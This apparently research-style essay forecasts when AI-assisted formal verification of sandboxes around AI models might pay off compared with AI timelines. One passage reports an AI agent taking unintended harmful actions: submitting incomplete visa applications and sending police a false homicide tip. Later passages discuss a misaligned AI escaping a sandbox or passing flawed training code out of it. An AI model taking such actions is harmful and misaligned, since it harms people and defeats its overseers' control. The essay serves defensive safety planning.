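Other parts of the human work are disappearing faster. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, May 2026), a report on verifying eight pieces of cryptographic code, found that AI handled routine steps well. People still had to design the specifications, choose the mathematical abstractions and find loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a program repeats a loop. The report draws on only two theorems that the AI proved in full, plus some informal experiments.

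Its list already looks partly out of date. By October, Claude had written 239 proofs ruling out a crash on any input up to 64 megabytes, which usually requires reasoning about loops. DeepMind's agents also searched for their proofs autonomously, while people still guided and approved the specification. AI has therefore taken over more of the proof work, but not yet the specification.

For forecasting, it seems reasonable to assume that AI makes specification perhaps two or three times faster when people already know what they want. AI can draft a specification in minutes, but somebody has to check it. It helps to reintroduce old bugs to see whether the specification catches them, and to run the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. When people don't know what they want, as with a general definition of harm, faster drafting makes little difference.

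### Whether cheap proofs spread faster

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that adoption will remain slow. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products people build with them, and the spread of those products through the economy. That spread depends on how quickly people and organisations change their habits, and they expect it to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They compare AI to electric motors, which took decades to raise productivity much because factory owners first had to reorganise their buildings and working practices to suit the motors.

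That argument is about AI in general, but it fits formal verification well. Power stations, banks and hospitals have good reason to be cautious about replacing software, even with verified software. An AI can write a proof in a week, but regulators will take longer than that to accept the specification.

*To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* (Hansen, 2026) makes a similar argument about programmers. Hansen strongly favours formal verification but thinks it won't matter how well AI writes proofs if working engineers don't use them. Engineers first have to know that provably correct code is possible, and be comfortable enough with it to ask their AI tools for it. Hansen calls the hope that AI will make this understanding unnecessary "pure cope".

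Kleppmann expects AI to create demand for proofs as well as supply them, because people can't carefully review all the code that AI now writes, and a proof would let them accept it without reading every line. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, argues that once writing programs becomes very fast, the remaining commercial gains will come from making sure they are correct. Gavran cites a sharp rise in searches for formal methods over two years as a sign of growing interest.

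By November 2026, Keles (2026) had written in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI had made formal verification mainstream, citing the growing number of startups and the attention from leading developers of programming tools. This is good evidence that demand has changed since university teams finished proofs that nobody had asked for, but it isn't evidence of full adoption. Keles is also cautious about the benefits, because people mean very different things by "formally verified" and verified systems can still have bugs.

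The new projects have one advantage over the cases that support the slow view. To use miTLS or ExpressOS, people had to replace software they already had. DeepMind proved properties of code Signal had already written, and many of Anthropic's proofs also needed no changes to the code. In such cases, users have the code before anyone starts the proof, so they don't have to adopt anything. HACMS's managers had advised against verifying existing code because it was too difficult. If AI has made this practical, it removes one of the largest delays in the academic record.

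The developers still have to change their habits. A proof applies to one version of the code, and libraries change all the time. For routine use, Signal or the maintainers of the 123 libraries would have to re-run the proofs with each release and delay the release if a proof failed. Mozilla did this for HACL*, so it's feasible, but the 2026 projects were too recent to have a similar record.

### Correcting each reference class

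Of the three classes, the in-house class gains the least time from faster proofs, even though the example with 2.5 years of proof used that class's median. Amazon's model checker, Microsoft's SDV and Facebook's Infer all ran their checks automatically, so their lags included few person-years of proof writing. Most of the time went into building usable tools and getting engineers to rely on them. AI instead changes the strength of the guarantee. A company that could once manage only a bug-finder might now get a proof in the same two to nine years, or sooner if it already has a specification.

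AI may reduce how much finished work crash programmes need to inherit. HACMS could fly seL4 within three years only because other people had already spent five years designing and verifying it. A programme that starts today with a clear specification but no verified component could plausibly produce one within its own schedule. It would still need time to modify the machine and test it against attackers, so one and a half to five years remains a sensible range for a demonstration, though more projects now qualify for it.

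AI-written proofs shorten the delays in the academic class most for existing software with a short specification. If the proof takes weeks and nobody has to switch to new code, a lag of more than ten years could fall to one or two. If users have to replace their software, much of the old delay remains, because after their proofs, CompCert took up to nine years to reach routine use and seL4 took up to ten. If the theory doesn't exist yet, cutting the proof time by a factor of 100 helps only after someone has developed the theory.

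## Comparing payoff dates with AI timelines

A corrected lag gives a payoff date. Whether that date is early enough depends on when very capable AI arrives, and people's estimates of that differ by more than a decade. The calculation below compares the two dates for one tool, verified software around a model.

### What current AI timelines forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently moved toward shorter timelines too. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts AI as good as the best human AI researchers within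 a couple of years.

Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects a longer wait. He debated the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The latest dates come from a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

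| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
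| Surveyed experts | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the same assumption when he gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

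Some of the forecasts in the table differ because they are about different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes between the time until an AI has some ability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until people can no longer change the outcome. Erdil's 20% is for a feedback loop in which AI rapidly improves AI using a fixed supply of chips, whereas the 2040 median is for full automation by any route. The feedback loop matters more for a verified sandbox, which should be in place before an AI can break out of an ordinary one. That could be many years before AI has automated the whole economy.

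Much of the recent shortening in timelines comes from one investigation. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

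The result surprised the AI Futures Project. In its most aggressive model, the chance of so much AI-driven acceleration by November 2026 had been less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which predicted a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these extrapolations use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

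Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings but later decided that people were overreacting. Anthropic may have sped up partly by giving its researchers more computing power for experiments, which METR didn't rule out. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest models, and Tadepalli calculates a speed-up of only about 1.3 times from their answers. Tadepalli adds that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon master fields where data is harder to collect.

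The survey probably errs in the other direction. It gives an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if AGI does come this century, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Together, these give roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The survey closed in May 2026, six months before METR published its assessment. The experts expected that by the end of 2026, the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

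*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a report on the same panel, gave a median forecast of 60% that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics. AI solved one in 2026. That fits a wider pattern of underestimating AI progress, though it doesn't refute a 60% forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too.

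Even one person's timeline can change a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median date was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo now thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. The timeline used to justify a three-year verification project could easily change before the project ends.

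### The chance of a payoff before a given date

The start of 2029 and the start of 2040 are useful dates to test because they match Erdil's two forecasts and are far enough apart to show how much the deadline matters. Suppose an organisation decides at the start of 2027 to put verified isolation software around AI agents. Partial payoff means routine use in one AI company, and full adoption means standard practice across the AI industry.

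If three reference classes are plausible, the chance of a payoff within t years is:

P(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t)

Here w, the weight on a class, is the probability that it is the right comparison, and F(t) is the chance that a project in that class reaches the payoff within t years. The weights add up to 100%.

Every number in the first three columns below is an assumption:

| | In-house team | Crash programme | Academic formal methods | Weighted result |
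|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 60% | 20% | 20% | |
| Routine use before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 5% | 19% |
| Routine use before 2040 | 85% | 70% | 50% | 75% |
| Standard practice before 2029 | 1% | 0% | 0% | under 1% |
| Standard practice before 2040 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 24% |

For routine use before 2029, the calculation is:

(0.6 × 25%) + (0.2 × 15%) + (0.2 × 5%) = 15% + 3% + 1% = 19%

The in-house class gets most of the weight because AI companies own the software around their models. The academic class gets 20% in case the work needs new theory, such as a way to handle many threads running at once.

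The 25% is the share of the four in-house cases that reached routine use within two years. All four did so within nine years, but companies seldom publish their failures, so the figure for 2040 is 85% instead of 100%. HACMS has no dated case of routine use, and its 15% and 70% are little more than guesses. Three of the five academic projects (HACL*, EverParse and CompCert) reached routine use within 13 years, while seL4 took longer and miTLS had only limited adoption after ten. Survivorship bias makes this share too optimistic as well.

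The chances of provable AI safety tools becoming standard practice are low because formal methods still weren't standard in cloud software 13 years after Amazon adopted them, or in the defence industry 12 years after HACMS began. But only a few companies build the most capable AI, so an industry-wide change would require fewer decisions, which keeps the chances from being even lower.

Changing one input at a time shows which matter most for routine use before 2029:

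| Input | Range tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for an in-house team | 10% to 50% | 10% to 34% |
| Chance for a crash programme | 5% to 30% | 17% to 22% |
| Chance for an academic project | 0% to 20% | 18% to 22% |
| Weight on the in-house class, with the rest split equally | 40% to 80% | 16% to 22% |

The in-house chance affects the result most, and its starting value of 25% comes from one case, Facebook's use of Infer, which Facebook had bought ready-made. A forecaster who counted from the start of 2025, because some suitable work had already begun, would have four years instead of two. Two of the four in-house cases reached routine use within four years, which raises the in-house chance to 50% and the overall result to 34%, even with the other chances unchanged.

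The choice of payoff affects the estimate more than the weights do. Putting all the weight on one class gives anywhere from a 5% to a 25% chance before 2029, depending on the class, and moderate changes to the weights matter less. The chance before 2040 is 75% or 24%, depending on the payoff chosen.

### Why the two dates are not independent

Fast AI progress brings the AI date closer and also makes proofs easier to produce, so the AI date and the payoff date are not independent. It would therefore be a mistake to assume the same lags when comparing the payoff date with each possible AI date.

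AI has improved especially quickly in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. Patel expects AI research to speed up because much of it also consists of well-defined problems with measurable results. Proving that a program meets its specification is the same kind of task, so if Patel is right about AI research, proofs should also keep getting cheaper quickly.

Adoption probably won't speed up as much. The AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report on a study of programmers who used AI agents. The programmers produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. Proofs could be delayed in the same way, because people still have to approve the specifications.

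Suppose, in the same example, that AI progress is either slow or fast. In the slow scenario, the lags stay the same and very capable AI arrives at the start of 2040. In the fast scenario, it arrives at the start of 2029, but AI halves the in-house lags from 2, 4, 6 and 9 years to 1, 2, 3 and 4.5. Two of the four in-house cases would then reach routine use within two years, so the in-house chance rises to 50%. With assumed chances of 30% for a crash programme and 20% for an academic project, the weighted chance is 40%.

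| Lags used | AI arrives at the start of 2029 | AI arrives at the start of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 19% | 75% |
| Fast AI progress | 40% | 88% |

Only two of these results describe a consistent future, the 40% and the 75%. The 19% combines a short deadline with lags from a time of slower progress, which is the mistake a pessimist is likely to make. An optimist is more likely to arrive at the 88%, which assumes that AI makes everything faster except the arrival of dangerous AI. (It uses chances of 95%, 85% and 70% for the three classes.)

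To get an overall forecast, weight the two consistent results by the probability of each scenario. With Erdil's 20% for the fast one, the chance that routine use comes first is:

(0.2 × 40%) + (0.8 × 75%) = 68%

Treating the dates as independent would give 64%, which isn't a serious error. But the error is larger for shorter timelines. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such AI before 2029 at more than 50%. If the chance is 60%, for example, the correct result is 54%, while assuming independence gives 41%. The mistake therefore matters most for people with short timelines, who may dismiss verified software for the wrong reason.

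Full adoption is much less likely to come before very capable AI. Even if fast progress tripled the in-house chance of standard practice before 2029, from 1% to 3%, the weighted result would be about 2%. The chance that standard practice comes first would then be about 20% with Erdil's probability and 11% with the 60% example.

The assumption that fast progress halves the lags could be wrong. AI companies in a hurry may change their software faster than the proofs can be updated, or refuse to delay a release when a proof fails. Rapid progress can also lead a funder to abandon a project, as ARIA did when it cancelled its machine-learning award. If these effects fully offset the benefit of easier proofs, the result for the fast scenario would drop back to 19%.

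Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, and argues that a good plan has to work whether the crucial events come that soon or later. A five-year project with no useful results until the end would fail that test, but a project to verify one AI company's sandbox in stages could pass it, because each stage would be useful on its own.

### Whether partial payoffs come sooner

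Some benefit almost has to come before full adoption, since an industry is unlikely to adopt a tool that has never helped anyone. The useful question is how much sooner it comes. The table counts the first benefit at any of the four lower payoff levels and starts each clock when the project or programme began:

| Case | Class | First benefit | Years to first benefit | Years to standard practice |
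|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLA+ at Amazon | In-house team | Data-loss bug found in DynamoDB's design | about 1 | more than 13 |
| SLAM at Microsoft | In-house team | Bug found in a Windows driver | about 1 | never, since Microsoft withdrew the resulting product |
| HACMS | Crash programme | Quadcopter withstood six weeks of attacks | about 1.5 | more than 12 |
| Project Everest | Academic, with unusual support | Flaws found in the draft of TLS 1.3 | about 2 at most | not reached after about 10 |
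| seL4 | Academic | Bugs found and the kernel proved correct | 5 at most | more than 20 |
| Safeguarded AI | Crash programme | Demonstration of verified security software | planned for 3.5 at most | too early to tell |

In the completed cases, the first benefit came within five years. Where the tool remained in use, reaching standard practice takes at least four times as long as reaching the first benefit. The gap is largest for Amazon, with 1 year to the first benefit and more than 13 to standard practice. The pattern holds in all three classes, so a forecaster who is unsure which class to use can still be fairly confident that some benefit would come early.

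However, these are mostly successful projects, and the first benefit was sometimes small. The first bug SLAM found was one Microsoft already knew about. An AI company's first verified component could likewise fix a real flaw without making a dangerous model much safer.

### The weakest part of the system

An attacker doesn't have to attack the part with a proof. Suppose there are three separate ways to steal a model's weights, which succeed with these probabilities:

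- breaking the sandbox software: 20%
- exploiting a flaw in the hardware: 10%
- using an employee's stolen password: 60%

If the three are independent and the attacker tries them all, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4) = 71%

A perfect proof for the sandbox removes the first route, but the total falls only to 64%. Better password protection that cut the third route from 60% to 10% would bring the total down to 35% without any proof. An attacker with time for only one attempt would choose the password anyway, so the proof would make no difference. The company might be worse off if it paid for the proof out of its ordinary security budget.

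Defenders of verified isolation reply that it does more than close one route of attack. In many systems, an attacker who takes over any component can reach all the others. If a system has 50 unverified components and each has a 10% chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. With isolation, the attacker must also escape the compromised component. If there is a 5% chance that the isolation fails despite the proof, the chance of reaching the critical parts falls from 99.5% to about 5%.

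In HACMS, the isolation of the helicopter's camera software held in this way. The reply is convincing for attacks that must cross the verified boundary, so engineers should put that boundary between the most exposed components and the most valuable ones. The boundary doesn't help against the stolen password, because the system treats the thief as an authorised user.

An AI agent can also do harm through channels that its operators left open. The AI Forecast Ledger describes an Anthropic report on unintended actions by Claude, which included submitting incomplete visa applications on a US government website and sending police a false tip about a homicide. A proof that an agent can't leave its sandbox doesn't prevent either action if the agent is allowed to use the web. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet. Isolation would have stopped both actions, but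 it also removes web access, which is part of what makes agents useful.

The largest risk may come from work the AI is allowed to send out of the sandbox rather than from an escape. Lifland and colleagues warn that AI companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals they intend, and that letting a misaligned one develop its own successors would be extremely dangerous. A company would run such a system for its research results, so it would want those results to leave the sandbox. The AI could then pass flawed training code to the people outside even if every proof about the sandbox held.

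They also expect that China could probably steal the method for training such an AI, and perhaps its weights. Verified software is more useful against this theft, particularly of the weights, which are too large to copy quickly through a narrow channel. The training method is harder to protect because it is much smaller and many employees know parts of it.

Verification can also reduce the damage outside AI companies. Dalrymple told ARIA that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send data over the internet that once went through dedicated wires, which exposes them to attack. A verified firewall between two sites would give them some protection from AI-assisted attackers, whichever company's model the attackers used. The sites' operators could install it without waiting for AI companies to change anything, but they would still have to secure the software behind it.

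Christiano wants companies to pause progress on frontier AI until both security and alignment are ready. Verified isolation could contribute a good deal to security but very little to alignment.

### Observations that should change the forecast

Several events in 2027 and 2028 would be good reasons to change the weights or the lags:

- **An AI company runs its agents in a verified sandbox and repeats the proofs with every release.** This would be routine use, and would support the in-house class more than a one-off demonstration would.
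- **ARIA's security demonstrations withstand professional attackers by the end of 2027.** The crash-programme class would then have a second success, this time with AI-written proofs. If ARIA changes the target again or misses the date, that class should get lower chances.
- **Signal or the maintainers of the libraries Claude worked on keep their proofs up to date.** If they do, adoption is speeding up along with proof writing. If the proofs still apply only to old versions in 2028, the academic class's problem with maintenance has survived the arrival of AI.
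- **Somebody proves isolation for a kernel that uses several processor cores.** AI companies run their models on large parallel systems, so this would reduce the chance that the work needs new theory, and with it the weight on the academic class.
- **A regulator, insurer or large customer requires proofs.** The chances of standard practice should rise in all three classes, because a lack of customers was one of the main causes of delay.
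- **Researchers prove a strong safety property of a frontier model itself.** That would be a reason to reconsider the class for proofs about models, but wouldn't say much about sandboxes.

News about AI timelines should change the probability of the fast scenario, not the sandbox's reference class. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the AI Futures Project's central forecast will have been wrong, and the slow scenario should get more weight.

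The formula also shows how far the weights should move. In the slow-progress example, if an AI company reaches routine use before 2029, the in-house class's weight should rise from 60% to 15/19, or 79%, because that class contributed 15 of the 19 percentage points. If no company has succeeded by then, the weight should fall only to 56%, because that result had a 75% chance even under the in-house class. Two years without a verified sandbox would be weak evidence that the in-house class was the wrong choice.
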